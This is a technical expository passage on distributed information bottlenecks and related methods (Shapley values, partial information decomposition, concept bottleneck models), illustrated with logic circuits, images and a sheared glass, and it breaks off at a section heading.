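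Other optimal messages may exist, including useful ones, but the loss is the same for all of them. In a task with many kinds of object, the theory therefore gives no reason to expect a tightening bottleneck to merge border collies with golden retrievers before merging them with teapots. Kolchinsky and colleagues also showed that nearly deterministic relationships, which include much of ordinary classification, have nearly the same problem.

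In the experiment on handwritten digits, the messages differed slightly from noisy copies because the noise model favoured compact clusters. With a modified penalty, described below, the messages sorted the ten digits into ten, six, three and finally one cluster as the bottleneck tightened. The groupings had no evident meaning. One three-cluster solution put the 1s in one cluster, the 7s in another and the remaining eight digits in the third, and repeat runs at the same setting grouped the digits differently.

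With separate bottlenecks, neither encoder can transmit a copy of Y, because each receives only one input and XOR depends on both. Each encoder can transmit only information about its own input, X₁ or X₂.

### Amounts of information that no β selects

However, separate bottlenecks do not make β a reliable control. The loss is βT − I(U;Y), which has the following values for three of the encodings in the table.

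| β | All information (T = 2) | Half a bit about each input (T = 1) | No information (T = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.20 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0 |

The lowest loss is always at one of the ends. To see that this holds for every intermediate encoding, suppose someone hands the second network the true value of X₂ for free. Predicting Y is then the same task as predicting X₁, so the network can learn at most I(U₁;X₁) about Y. The same argument applies with the inputs swapped. Without the free gift it can do no better, and hence

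$$I(U;Y) \le \min\big[I(U_1;X_1),\, I(U_2;X_2)\big] \le \tfrac{1}{2}T.$$

The curve on the distributed information plane therefore lies on or below the straight line from (0, 0) to (2, 1), and by Mrs. Gerber's Lemma it touches the line only at its ends. The loss is thus at least (β − ½)T. When β is below 0.5, using all the information minimizes the loss, and when β is above 0.5, using none does. At exactly 0.5 these two choices tie, and any amount in between gives a higher loss.

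Reaching points on the line itself would require the two channels to coordinate. If both encoders had access to the same coin toss, they could send everything on heads and nothing on tails, using one bit and gaining half a bit on average. The general theorem that Zaidi and colleagues give for distributed compression allows this kind of time-sharing. Murphy and Bassett's networks can't do this because they draw independent noise for each message. Time-sharing also wouldn't help anyone understand the gate, since it only alternates between the full model and no model.

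The single bottleneck has a related defect. For a deterministic relationship, its curve rises in a straight line of slope 1 and then goes flat, so an exact copy of Y is optimal for every β between 0 and 1, and at β = 1 all the noisier copies are equally good. Kolchinsky and colleagues saw this on the digits, where the standard loss gave only an uncompressed message, a clean copy of the label, or a message with no information at every β they tried. The switch from the copy to no information came at β ≈ 0.45 instead of the predicted 1, which they attributed to practical details of the optimisation.

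### What a gradual sweep passes through

No value of β favours the points in the middle of the curve, yet Murphy and Bassett's sweep on the XOR gate recorded points along its whole length.

Part of the answer lies in the KL penalty. If a Gaussian message has means at ±μ and noise of width σ, the smallest possible penalty is ½ log₂(1 + μ²/σ²) bits, and this keeps growing long after the message has become practically exact. The last scraps of certainty are therefore expensive, and the network gives them up gradually as β rises. A numerical estimate for the gate suggests that this gradual stretch ends when the messages still carry about 1.4 bits in total, at a β slightly below 0.5. (From a β of about 0.36, sending nothing would already give a lower loss, but small training steps do not get the network there.)

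Below roughly 1.4 bits, the network is not stable at any value of β. Its information falls towards zero over many small gradient steps while β hardly changes, and the points in this range are recorded during that fall. Each point still shows what the network can achieve with that amount of information. But β no longer gives the value of one more bit there, and a slower sweep would not let the network settle. Training a separate network at each fixed β, as in the vision transformer experiments, would leave a gap in the curve wherever it bends this way.

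### Training towards a fixed total

As one remedy, Kolchinsky and colleagues penalized the square of the total information used, T, so that each extra bit adds a larger penalty than the last. Their proof that this recovers every point on the curve assumes that the curve never bends upwards. The XOR curve does, but the squared penalty still works for most of it. When the loss is βT² − I(U;Y) and β = 0.264, using one bit gives −0.02, compared with 0 for using no information and 0.06 for using all of it. Values of β between about 0.23 and 0.35 cover every level up to roughly 1.84 bits. The squared penalty isn't guaranteed to work this well on other curves that bend upwards. For the XOR of three bits, predictive information at first grows as the cube of the total, more steeply than the penalty, and no value of β reaches some levels.

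In *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian*, Rodríguez Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2019) extended the idea to any penalty that rises ever more steeply. One version is exp[η(T − r)], where r is the desired amount of information and η is large. This penalty is almost zero below r and very large above it, so training ends with T close to r for a wide range of β. On the handwritten digits, they aimed for 2 bits and got approximately that at many different settings.

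It is simpler to name the total and penalise any departure from it, using a term

$$\gamma\,|T - C|,$$

where C is the target and γ is a fixed weight. For the XOR gate, any γ above 1 is enough to hold the best encoding at the target, because an extra bit about the inputs never yields more than one extra bit about Y. The comparison is then only among encodings that use the same total, and it no longer matters which way the curve bends. A target also lowers the risk of starting from a tight bottleneck. A network that has to use one bit somewhere, and has put all of it on X₁, can improve its predictions by moving some of it to X₂.

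The term comes from Burgess, Higgins and colleagues' 2018 paper on image generation, *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*. In one experiment, they gave a network the true properties of a simple white shape, each through its own noisy channel, and trained it to draw the shape. This setup is close to a distributed bottleneck with the picture as the output. During one run, they raised C, here a target for the KL penalty, from 0.5 to 25 nats. The network used only the shape's position at first, then began to use its size at around 6 nats, and its outline and rotation later.

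In *Surveying the space of descriptions of a composite system with machine learning* (2024; published in Physical Review Letters in 2025), Murphy, Zhang and Bassett applied the term to the total information used about a system's components. They measured that total with the lower bound described earlier instead of the KL penalty. The rest of their loss concerns how the components relate to one another, not the prediction of a separate output.

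For five interacting magnetic spins, each of which points up or down, one run was enough, with the target rising steadily from 0 to 5 bits. For sudoku boards and sequences of letters, Murphy and colleagues needed a separate run for every target. They kept γ low for the first half of each run, then raised it exponentially to its final value. For the spins and the sudoku boards, they also repeated each run five times and kept the best result. This is practical for sudoku, where a run takes a few minutes, but it gives up the main advantage of a sweep, which is covering all the targets in one run.

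## Boolean circuits: the decomposition checked against every subset of inputs

A Boolean circuit passes bits through logic gates until one output bit remains. Murphy and Bassett tested their method on a randomly generated circuit with ten inputs, X₁ to X₁₀, and one output, Y. Besides XOR gates, the circuit has AND gates, which output 1 only when both of their inputs are 1, and OR gates, which output 1 when at least one input is 1. The circuit's inputs are independent fair bits, so all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rows of its truth table are equally likely. The table completely describes the relationship between inputs and output.

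To calculate exactly how much a subset S of k inputs reveals about Y, sort the rows into 2ᵏ blocks, so that the inputs in S have the same values throughout each block. If Y is 1 in a fraction f_b of the rows in block b, then

$$I(X_S;Y) = H(Y) - \frac{1}{2^k}\sum_b h(f_b),$$

where h is again the entropy of a coin. For X₃ alone there are two blocks of 512 rows, and for a pair of inputs there are four blocks of 256. Each whole input costs exactly one bit, so a subset of k inputs sits at k bits on the horizontal axis of the distributed information plane. All 1,024 subsets fit on the same plot as the sweep, and a method that allocated information badly would trace a curve well below the best of them.

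The circuit is an easy test in other respects. Its inputs are independent, so no shared information is counted twice. The network also trains on rows drawn from the complete table, so it never has to generalise to new ones. The method doesn't save any work at this size. Checking every subset takes about a million row look-ups, while the sweep took about half an hour on one graphics card, including the information estimates. The method saves work when there are more inputs, since a hundred columns have about 10³⁰ subsets.

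### From ten inputs down to one

In the 2022 preprint, Murphy and Bassett gradually tightened the bottleneck. The prediction error rose in smooth steps, with flatter stretches where one approximation lasted over a range of β. The most detailed approximation used all ten inputs, and the next left out X₄ and X₅. A much coarser one used only X₃, X₆, X₈, X₉ and X₁₀. The last used X₃ alone, and by β ≈ 0.3 the network used no information from the inputs.

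X₃ lasts longest because its signal passes through the fewest gates on its way to Y. At each AND or OR gate, another input can override the signal. For example, an AND gate outputs 0 whenever its other input is 0, whatever the signal is.

X₁₀ is useful without X₆, X₈ and X₉, even though all four inputs pass through the same XOR gate late in the circuit. The single-gate calculation showed that when both inputs to an XOR gate are fair bits, knowing only one of them gives no information about the output. Murphy and Bassett attribute the usefulness of X₁₀ alone to the signal on the other side of the gate, which is 1 more often than not.

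A three-input circuit shows how this works. Let A, B and C be fair bits, and let

$$Y = C \text{ XOR } (A \text{ OR } B).$$

The OR gate outputs 1 in three cases out of four. Someone who knows only C can therefore guess that Y is the opposite of C and be right 75% of the time. The formula above gives the information in every subset:

| Inputs known | Information about Y (bits) |
|---|---|
| A, or B, or both | 0 |
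| C | 0.19 |
| A and C, or B and C | 0.50 |
| A, B and C | 1.00 |

Even complete knowledge of A and B gives no such advantage without C. C is a fair bit, so the XOR gate's output remains equally likely to be 0 or 1. If X₁₀ enters its gate directly and X₆, X₈ and X₉ have no other route to the output, those three inputs likewise carry no information about Y until X₁₀ is known. Ranking the inputs by their individual I(X_i;Y) would then put these three at the bottom, although they belong to the most informative subset of five. Murphy and Bassett's method instead orders the information in all the inputs together by how much it adds to the prediction, and they stress that it does not rank inputs individually.

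The 2024 analysis follows the plot in the other direction, from little information to a lot, and gives a consistent order, with X₃ first and then the pair X₃ and X₁₀. It also found three pairs of inputs with identical roles in the circuit: X₁ and X₂, X₄ and X₅, and X₈ and X₉. The network compressed the inputs in each pair almost identically, although the training data didn't identify the pairs.

### Two reports of the same check

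Murphy and Bassett compared the sweep with all 1,024 subsets in both papers. In 2022 they wrote that every subset the method used was the most informative one of its size, but in 2024 they wrote that the curve closely followed the upper edge of the subsets and that the method identified "a majority of the most informative subsets". They gave no reason for the weaker wording, which was already in the first version of the later paper, *Information decomposition to identify relevant variation in complex systems with machine learning* (Murphy and Bassett, 2023), posted in July 2023.

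By then they had trained the network again with different settings:

| | 2022 | 2023 and 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Units in each of three hidden layers | 128 | 256 |
| Range of β | 0.0001 to 0.3 | 0.0005 to 5 |
| Steps in the sweep | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| Steps per tenfold rise in β | about 57,500 | 12,500 |
| An input counts as used if | its KL penalty exceeds a threshold | its message carries at least 0.1 bits |

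The later sweep raised β more than four times as fast, but still slowly enough not to affect the decomposition, so speed is probably not the main reason.

The two statements are also about different subsets, so both can be true. The 2022 statement is about the subsets that appeared in the sweep, and the 2024 statement is about the best possible subset of each size. A sweep that passed through only four subsets, each the best of its size, would satisfy the 2022 statement and still miss more than half of the ten best subsets.

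When inputs have identical roles, a good sweep will probably skip some subset sizes. In the three-input circuit above, the best subset of two inputs is C with either A or B, which gives 0.50 bits about Y for 2 bits used. A network can do better by keeping all of C and taking half a bit each from A and B. If the messages about A and B are each wrong 11% of the time, the total is still 2 bits, but the information about Y rises to 0.56 bits. Under the 0.1-bit rule, this allocation counts as using all three inputs, so a well-trained network might never register as using two. The interactive tutorial *Where is the information in data?* (Murphy and Bassett, 2024) supports this point for simpler cases. It maps the possible allocations for two inputs and shows that an even split is best for both AND and XOR gates.

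The ten-input circuit has three such pairs and four other inputs. If the members of each pair join the approximation together and no input leaves again as the total grows, the sweep can register at most seven of the ten sizes, which is still a majority. The 2022 sweep fits this explanation, since X₄ and X₅ dropped out together, taking the approximation from ten inputs to eight. This is an inference from the published results, and a list of the missing sizes would confirm or refute it. If it is right, the weaker wording reflects the limits of comparing partial messages with whole inputs more than a failure of the method.

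### Logistic regression on smaller circuits

In the supplement to the 2024 paper, Murphy and Bassett generated six more circuits, with three to six inputs, and compared their method with two common ways of scoring the importance of inputs.

Logistic regression, the simpler of the two, gives each input a weight, adds up the weighted inputs, and converts the sum into a probability that Y is 1. A large weight, positive or negative, marks an important input. But like additive models, it can't represent interactions between inputs, and in an XOR gate the effect of one input depends entirely on the other. Setting X₁ to 1 raises Y when X₂ is 0 and lowers it when X₂ is 1. These effects cancel on average, so the best weight for X₁ is zero.

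In four of the six circuits, the logistic model captured less than 0.2 bits about the output Y. It did best on a circuit where only one of the four gates was an XOR, capturing 0.75 bits and predicting Y correctly 94% of the time. Its weights identified one or more of the most informative inputs in four circuits, but a model that predicts so little can't reliably identify the rest.

### Shapley values

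Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its players. Imagine the players joining one at a time, and credit each with the increase in winnings at the moment of joining. The credit depends on the order, so a player's Shapley value is the average over all possible orders. Here the players are the inputs and the winnings are the information about Y. For n inputs, the value of input i is

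$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \text{ without } i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\Big[I(X_{S\cup\{i\}};Y) - I(X_S;Y)\Big],$$

where |S| is the number of inputs in S, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those inputs come before i.

In the circuit Y = C XOR (A OR B), C adds 0.19 bits of information about Y when it is the first input included, 0.50 when it is second and 1.00 when it is last. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.56 bits. A and B get 0.22 each. The values always add up to the information that all the inputs together provide about Y, which for a deterministic circuit is H(Y), here 1 bit.

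Researchers more often use Shapley values to explain a single prediction, such as why a model refused one person's loan. Murphy and Bassett used a version that covers the whole dataset, and treated the truth table as a perfect model so that no training error could affect the values. The calculation needs the information in every subset of inputs, so it is practical only for small circuits. For larger problems, such as the glass discussed later, they estimated the values by sampling.

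Shapley values account for interactions, and they were more informative about the circuits than the logistic weights. In all six circuits, their ranking of the inputs matched the order in which inputs appeared in the distributed bottleneck's allocation. This is good evidence that the allocation order reflects real importance, because the Shapley calculation uses neither a neural network nor a penalty.

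This agreement isn't guaranteed. Suppose the outcome has two unrelated parts, a noisy copy of A that carries 0.3 bits about A and the XOR of B and C. The Shapley values are 0.3 for A and 0.5 each for B and C. But the best allocation takes all its information from A when the total is small, because a little information about B and C gives almost none about their XOR. A would therefore appear first on the distributed information plane despite having the lowest Shapley value. The six random circuits happened to contain no such conflict.

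### What the allocation curves add

A Shapley value is a single number for each input, and very different relationships can have the same values. For example, the XOR of three fair bits and their majority vote, which is 1 when at least two of them are 1, both have an entropy of 1 bit. The three inputs are interchangeable in both, so every Shapley value is one third of a bit. Yet any one input provides 0.19 bits of information about the majority vote and any two provide 0.50 bits, while one or two inputs provide no information about the XOR.

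One of Murphy and Bassett's circuits had three inputs and only XOR gates. Its three allocation curves coincided, which suggests that the inputs had equivalent roles. The predictive information stayed close to zero until the network used a good deal of information about all three inputs, then rose steeply, which shows that the inputs predict the output only in combination. With subsets of whole inputs, the predictive information jumps from zero to a full bit when the third input is added. The sweep moved smoothly between these values by using partial messages about all three.

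In a second three-input circuit, by contrast, predictive information rose as soon as the network received any information about X₃. The curve for X₃ climbed quickly and then levelled off. The curves for X₁ and X₂ coincided, rising slowly at first and then more steeply as the total grew. One would expect this pattern when one input is useful by itself and the other two matter only together.

The same pattern of three curves appeared in the plot for another circuit, and the diagrams showed that both circuits contained the same arrangement of an AND and an XOR gate. The second circuit's entire set of curves also appeared in the plot for a third, larger circuit, which contained the second circuit's wiring. A recurring pattern of curves can therefore point to a recurring part of a relationship, which a list of importance scores could not do.

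Murphy and Bassett made these connections while looking at the circuit diagrams. They did not test whether someone who saw only the curves could work out the gates, and six random circuits are too few to establish how often different relationships produce similar curves. No method that uses only inputs and outputs can determine the exact wiring, because different circuits can have the same truth table. For example, engineers can build an XOR from AND, OR and NOT gates.

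### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Partial information decomposition (PID), introduced by Paul Williams and Randall Beer in 2010, takes a different approach to the same problem. It separates the ways in which several variables can hold information about a target. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) illustrates two of these ways with a pair of letters. If one letter contains an encrypted message and the other explains how to decrypt it, neither reveals anything alone. The information is synergistic because it is available only from the combination. If both letters contain the same plain message, either one is enough, and the information is redundant. Information is unique to one of the two variables if that variable provides it alone and the other does not.

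For two inputs, write R for the redundant part, U₁ and U₂ for the unique parts, and S for the synergistic part. They must satisfy

$$\begin{aligned} I(X_1;Y) &= R + U_1,\\ I(X_2;Y) &= R + U_2,\\ I(X_1,X_2;Y) &= R + U_1 + U_2 + S. \end{aligned}$$

For an XOR gate with fair inputs, each input alone has zero information about Y. If no part can be negative, R, U₁ and U₂ are all zero and the full bit is synergy. The same reasoning gives an exact decomposition when one input is biased, as in the circuit Y = C XOR (A OR B), where the XOR gate's inputs are C and the biased output of the OR gate. The OR output alone has no information about Y, so there is no redundancy. C has 0.19 bits of unique information, and the remaining 0.81 bits are synergy.

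The distributed bottleneck does not produce these amounts. Its curves can suggest synergy when predictive information rises slowly and then steeply, but they do not measure how much there is. Redundancy is even harder to see. If two columns record the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit, PID would classify all the information they provide about the outcome as redundant, whereas the bottleneck's allocation can make one column look irrelevant.

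PID, however, treats every input as a whole. It can measure how much the hour of the day and the temperature jointly reveal about bike rentals, but not which hours or temperatures must be distinguished to predict rentals. The bottleneck's distinguishability matrices show this.

### Why there is no agreed way to calculate it

The three equations above have four unknowns, so they don't have a unique solution. One of the unknowns, usually the redundancy, needs its own definition, and researchers disagree about which definition is right.

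In the standard example, the inputs are two independent fair bits and the target is the pair of them. Each input has 1 bit of information about the target, and together they have 2. One solution to the three equations gives each input 1 bit of unique information, with no redundancy or synergy. Another gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, with no unique information. Williams and Beer's own measure gives the second answer, which critics found strange because the two bits are independent. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches since 2010 and find no consensus. Some of the properties researchers want from a measure are provably incompatible, so no measure can have all of them.

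A separate problem is that the number of terms grows very quickly with the number of inputs. With three inputs, information available either from X₁ alone or from X₂ and X₃ together needs its own term. Each term corresponds to a list of groups of inputs, any one of which is enough to obtain the information. No group may contain another, because if X₁ is enough, then X₁ with X₂ is too. There are 4 such lists for two inputs, 18 for three, 166 for four and 7,579 for five. Murphy and Bassett put the number at about 5 × 10²² for eight inputs and note that it is unknown for ten, the number of inputs in their circuit.

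### Making the decomposition practical

*The Fast Möbius Transform* (Jansma, Mediano and Rosas, 2024) speeds up the full calculation. Once someone has chosen a measure of redundancy, the terms follow from it by repeated subtraction, but it is hard to keep track of what to subtract from what. The paper gives a formula for calculating the coefficients of these subtractions directly. Existing software had managed three inputs in practice. The formula produced the coefficients for five inputs in less than an hour on a laptop, and they need to be calculated only once. On the XOR of five bits, the method correctly placed the whole bit in the term for information that requires all five inputs. Six inputs would have more than 7.8 million terms, and Jansma and colleagues estimate that the table of coefficients would exceed 400 gigabytes.

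Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, avoid the individual terms altogether. They calculate two averages that come out the same under every definition of redundancy:

$$\bar r = \frac{\sum_i I(X_i;Y)}{I(X;Y)}, \qquad \bar v = \frac{\sum_i I(X_i;Y\,|\,\text{all other inputs})}{I(X;Y)}.$$

The average degree of redundancy, r̄, is the average number of single inputs that can each supply a given piece of the information. The average degree of vulnerability, v̄, is the average number of inputs whose individual loss would make that piece unavailable. Three identical copies of Y give r̄ = 3 and v̄ = 0, while the XOR of three bits gives r̄ = 0 and v̄ = 3. The majority vote has the same Shapley values as the XOR, but r̄ and v̄ distinguish the two, since the majority vote gives r̄ = 0.57 and v̄ = 1.5.

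The number of quantities to calculate grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. Gutknecht and colleagues applied the measures to layers of an image network with up to 2,048 activations, treating each activation as an input. In smaller networks trained on handwritten digits, they silenced neurons one at a time and found that a neuron's contribution to v̄ correlated with the resulting loss of accuracy (rank correlation 0.72).

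Each quantity can still be hard to estimate. The vulnerability of one input depends on the information that all the others jointly provide, and a dataset contains only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of 2,048 activations. The measured vulnerability was zero in every layer of the large network, which could reflect either real redundancy or the way it was estimated. If every training image still produces a unique pattern after one activation is removed, a direct count will give that activation a vulnerability of zero.

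Murphy and Bassett suggest using the distributed bottleneck to decide which PID terms are worth calculating. Their circuit would suit this approach, since one of its approximations uses only five inputs (X₃, X₆, X₈, X₉ and X₁₀), and a full decomposition of five inputs is now feasible. Combining the two methods would need more care for data with overlapping columns, because a decomposition of only the columns that the bottleneck keeps could not detect their redundancy with the ones it discards.

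## Pictures: how the choice of components shapes the approximations

The inputs to a logic circuit are already separate, but a position in a picture can be split into components in many ways, such as horizontal and vertical coordinates or distances from a few landmarks. Each way gives the bottlenecks different components to compress. Murphy and Bassett used pictures in their 2022 preprint to show how much this choice matters.

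They treated a picture as a relationship between position, the input X, and colour, the output Y. Each picture is a dataset, and each pixel is an example. A trained network can repaint the picture by predicting the colour at every position, and so can every approximation in a sweep. Readers can therefore see a whole approximation at once, which is impossible for a table with a dozen columns.

### Four versions of the Mona Lisa

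Murphy and Bassett reduced Leonardo da Vinci's *Mona Lisa* to 600 by 400 pixels. For each description of position, they raised β from 0.000001 to 3 in a single run. To display an approximation, they picked 1,024 colours at random from the painting and gave each position the one the network rated most probable. This hides uncertainty, since an area can appear in one flat colour even when the network gives several colours similar probabilities.

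The first version used the horizontal and vertical coordinates as components. As β rose, the painting broke up into coarser and coarser blocks. This choice of components produces blocks because once the horizontal encoder stops distinguishing two neighbouring columns, the network must give both columns the same colours at every height. The horizontal information disappeared first. The last approximation used only height, so it could contain only horizontal bands. Height therefore explains more of the colour in this painting than horizontal position does.

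In the second version, the components were projections onto six axes, each measuring how far a position lies along one direction. Any two of them determine the position, so the other four are redundant, and the loss penalizes the overlap. As the bottlenecks tightened, the network came to use only two axes, and the blocks became diamonds because those axes were tilted. Choosing between axes is less arbitrary than choosing between the earlier Celsius and Fahrenheit columns, because some directions describe the colours with less information than others.

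The third version gave the network the distances from a position to four fixed points. Positions at the same distance from a point lie on a circle around it, so compressing a distance merges positions along arcs instead of straight lines. The resulting series of approximations to the same painting looked different in kind from the blocks and diamonds.

With no decomposition and a single bottleneck, the network could compress a copy of the colour, as it could with the XOR gate's output. Only the predicted colours deteriorated, so this series does not show how colour depends on position.

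Murphy and Bassett's interactive tutorial includes a small version of the experiment that runs in a web browser. The picture is a four-by-four board of tiles, and readers can change each tile's colour before training. On one preset board, the information about the row falls to zero first, which leaves only vertical stripes.

### Seven images that each contain one bit

Nobody knows the right way to simplify the *Mona Lisa*, so Murphy and Bassett also made seven black-and-white images with simpler structures. Each is half black and half white, which gives the colour an entropy of exactly 1 bit. They trained two networks of matching size on every image. One had a single bottleneck with an eight-number message, and the other had separate bottlenecks for the horizontal and vertical coordinates, each with a four-number message.

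With the single bottleneck, the seven sweeps were nearly identical, and the information dropped to zero at β = 1 whatever the image looked like.

With two bottlenecks, the sweeps differed. If the network needs T bits in total to determine the colour exactly, the loss for the exact picture is βT − 1, which is lower than the loss for pure noise only when β is below 1/T.

Two of the images were vertical stripes, and for these the network used no vertical information at any β. One bit about the horizontal coordinate is enough, and both sweeps ended at β = 1. The checkerboard needs two bits, whether the column is odd or even and whether the row is, and its colour is the XOR of the two. Its sweep ended at β = 0.5, with both components disappearing together.

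The two striped images had stripes of different widths, but their sweeps looked the same. Telling apart many narrow stripes takes a more complicated function than telling apart a few wide ones, but the encoder computes that function before the bottleneck, where complexity isn't penalized. In both cases the encoder sends one bit, for black or white. The sweep measures how much information the network uses about each component, not how it processes that information. Positions in stripes of the same colour are indistinguishable, so the distinguishability matrix would show the difference as a finer pattern for narrower stripes.

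A checkerboard with warped, rounded boundaries needed more information than the regular one, and its sweep ended at a smaller β. The network's approximation had two stable stages, keeping the rounded boundaries until β reached about 0.06 and then switching to a cruder version with straight horizontal and vertical edges. The network simplified the most intricate of the seven images in a series of distinct steps, the last of which used only the vertical coordinate.

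### Why a slanted edge is expensive

An image divided by one slanted line takes a lot of information to describe through horizontal and vertical bottlenecks, even though to a person it is about as simple as an image can be. This is because the position of the edge in each row depends on how high the row is.

A square split along its diagonal into a black and a white triangle shows the cost. Suppose each message says which of 2ᵏ equal strips its coordinate falls in, which takes k bits. The two messages together place the position in one of 4ᵏ small squares. The colour is certain in all of them except the 2ᵏ squares on the diagonal, where black and white are equally likely. So

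$$T = 2k, \qquad I(U;Y) = 1 - 2^{-k}.$$

| Bits about each coordinate | Total information used (bits) | Information about the colour (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.94 |

Every two extra bits only halve the remaining uncertainty, and no finite amount of information gives the exact picture. Going from 2 to 4 bits gains 0.125 bits about the colour per bit used, while going from 6 to 8 gains only 0.03. A rising β therefore removes the finest detail along the edge first. (Equal strips may not be the best messages of their size, but they show why the returns diminish.)

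Knowing only the exact horizontal coordinate gives 0.28 bits of information about the colour. The best prediction is then a steady fade from black on one side to white on the other. Murphy and Bassett's sweep on their own slanted image lost the vertical information first and ended with a similar horizontal gradient.

Describing each position by its distance from the edge, positive on one side and negative on the other, would remove the difficulty. One bit about that distance determines the colour, and the sweep would end at β = 1, as it does for stripes. The circle among the seven images also needs only one bit, about the distance from its centre. With horizontal and vertical bottlenecks, the network instead used information about both coordinates and gradually replaced the curve with straight-edged blocks.

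### Who chooses the components

This is a serious objection to reading the approximations as the structure of a relationship. A picture of two vertical stripes looks no more complex when rotated by 45 degrees, but the information needed to reproduce it exactly goes from one bit to an unlimited amount. Nothing about the *Mona Lisa* makes blocks, diamonds or arcs the natural way to approximate it. An analyst who saw only one of the series could easily mistake a property of the coordinates for a property of the painting.

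The components have to mean something to the analyst before training starts. Choosing whichever components give an accurate approximation with the least information is not enough. If any component is allowed, that choice is the colour itself, and the method then returns the same uninformative series of approximations as a single bottleneck.

Murphy and Bassett list this freedom as a limitation of the method, but respond that it puts "domain expertise and careful analysis center-stage". This is a reasonable answer for many scientific problems, where the measured variables already have meanings and researchers want to know which ones matter. It is weaker when experts disagree or the useful variables are unknown, because the sweep does not show whether the components were badly chosen. High information use across all the components could mean that the relationship is complicated, as with the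 warped checkerboard, or that the components do not suit it, as with the slanted edge.

Conclusions that hold when the analysis is repeated with different components are more likely to be about the relationship itself. In 2024, Murphy and Bassett tested this by describing the same simulated glass in two ways.

### From pixels to named concepts

The problem is harder when a picture is the input instead of the dataset. A network that identifies birds from photographs receives hundreds of thousands of pixel values, and learning that it used 0.01 bits about one of them would not be useful. *The FIX Benchmark* (2024) argues that when a method scores the importance of inputs, the scores are only as easy to interpret as the inputs. It calls for groups of pixels or words that match how experts in a field think, and notes that in practice the experts have to supply these groups.

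Concept bottleneck models use components that people have already named. One part of the network, trained on human labels, predicts concepts such as "round" or "striped" from the image, and another part predicts the answer from those concepts alone. Users can inspect the predicted concepts and correct any that are wrong.

However, the concept values can carry information that their names do not suggest. A network might output 0.91 for "striped" on one species and 0.94 on another, and the second part could learn to identify the species from that difference. Researchers call this leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2026) introduces an information-theoretic framework for characterising it.

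Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, try to reduce leakage with a penalty on information. If X is the image, Z the network's internal representation, C the concepts and Y the answer, training aims to maximise

$$I(Z;C) + I(C;Y) - \beta\, I(X;C).$$

The first two terms reward concepts that can be inferred from the representation and that predict the answer, and the last penalises the information the concepts carry about the image, I(X;C). The network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each concept and adds Gaussian noise, much as in the distributed bottleneck. One training version estimates I(X;C) directly from samples, and the other replaces it with a bound based on entropies.

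Galliamov and colleagues' design differs from Murphy and Bassett's. Its penalty covers all the concepts together, so it does not show how information is divided among them. Galliamov and colleagues also fixed β at 0.5 for their main experiments instead of sweeping it, which gives one model rather than a series of approximations.

They added the penalty to several existing concept models and tested them on three image collections. The most detailed results are for photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 labelled concepts. The table gives results for the version that estimates I(X;C) directly. The impurity score compares how well the learned concepts predict one another with how well the true labels do, and a score of 0, meaning no difference, is ideal.

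| Concept model | Species accuracy, without → with penalty | Impurity, without → with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Graded concept values, both parts trained together | 70.8% → 72.6% | 4.7 → 2.0 |
| Yes-or-no concept values, parts trained separately | 64.4% → 69.1% | 3.8 → 3.7 |
| ProbCBM, which predicts a distribution for each concept | 71.8% → 73.4% | 4.3 → 2.6 |
| IntCEM, trained with user corrections in mind | 75.9% → 77.3% | 8.7 → 6.1 |
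| AR-CBM, which predicts concepts in sequence | 76.1% → 77.4% | 3.9 → 2.7 |

Concept accuracy stayed at about 95% or 96%. The gains in species accuracy are consistent but small compared with the remaining gap to an unrestricted network, which reached 91.9%. Training time mattered more than the penalty. Increasing it from 100 to 1,000 passes through the data raised the first model's accuracy in the table from 70.8% to 79.5% without the penalty, and adding the penalty then raised it to 81.0%. On a second collection, of 50 animal species, the penalty made little difference to accuracy and sometimes lowered it. On a third, of 32 varied classes, the penalty raised the first model's accuracy from 79.7% to 86.0%, close to the unrestricted network's 86.6%.

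Galliamov and colleagues also replaced predicted concepts with their true values, as a user correcting mistakes would. For the first model on the birds, accuracy averaged over different numbers of corrections was 54.4% without the penalty and 64.6% with it. Both averages are below the accuracies reported for the same models with no corrections. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of steady improvement under the penalty, unless the correction experiments used differently trained models.

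The evidence that limiting information caused these improvements is mixed. The penalty lowered the estimated information about the image in IntCEM's concepts but raised it in the first model's. Galliamov and colleagues suggest that the original model had discarded useful information along with the irrelevant part, and that the penalised model kept more of what predicts the species. But that model's accuracy on birds varied only between 72.2% and 72.9% when β changed from 0.1 to 0.9, which is surprising if the penalty is responsible. The penalised models also have noise added to their concepts, unlike the originals. Training with the noise but with β set to zero would show how much of the benefit comes from the penalty.

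Even when the components are named concepts, the approximations depend on which concepts someone chooses to include. When Galliamov and colleagues removed the half of the concepts most informative about the species, the first model's impurity rose to 16.3 without the penalty and 13.2 with it. A network that lacks the concepts it needs can predict better by passing the missing information through the ones that remain. Removing that information could make the concepts cleaner but the predictions worse. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) challenges the usual view that this leakage is undesirable.

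## A sheared glass: which local structure predicts a rearrangement

A solid block shears when its top moves sideways while its bottom stays still. A glass under slow shear responds like a spring at first. Then a small group of particles suddenly slips into a new arrangement, and the stress drops. More of these rearrangements follow as the shear continues. Physicists want to know which features of the particles' positions predict where the next one will start.

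Weak places in a crystal are visible as breaks in its regular pattern, but a glass has no such pattern. In *Predicting plasticity in disordered solids from structural indicators*, Richard, Ozawa and colleagues (2020) compared 18 ways of scoring how likely each particle is to rearrange. Materials scientists had long used free volume, the empty space around a particle, to predict failure in metallic glasses, but it did much worse than the best scores.

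### Simulated glasses and their triggers

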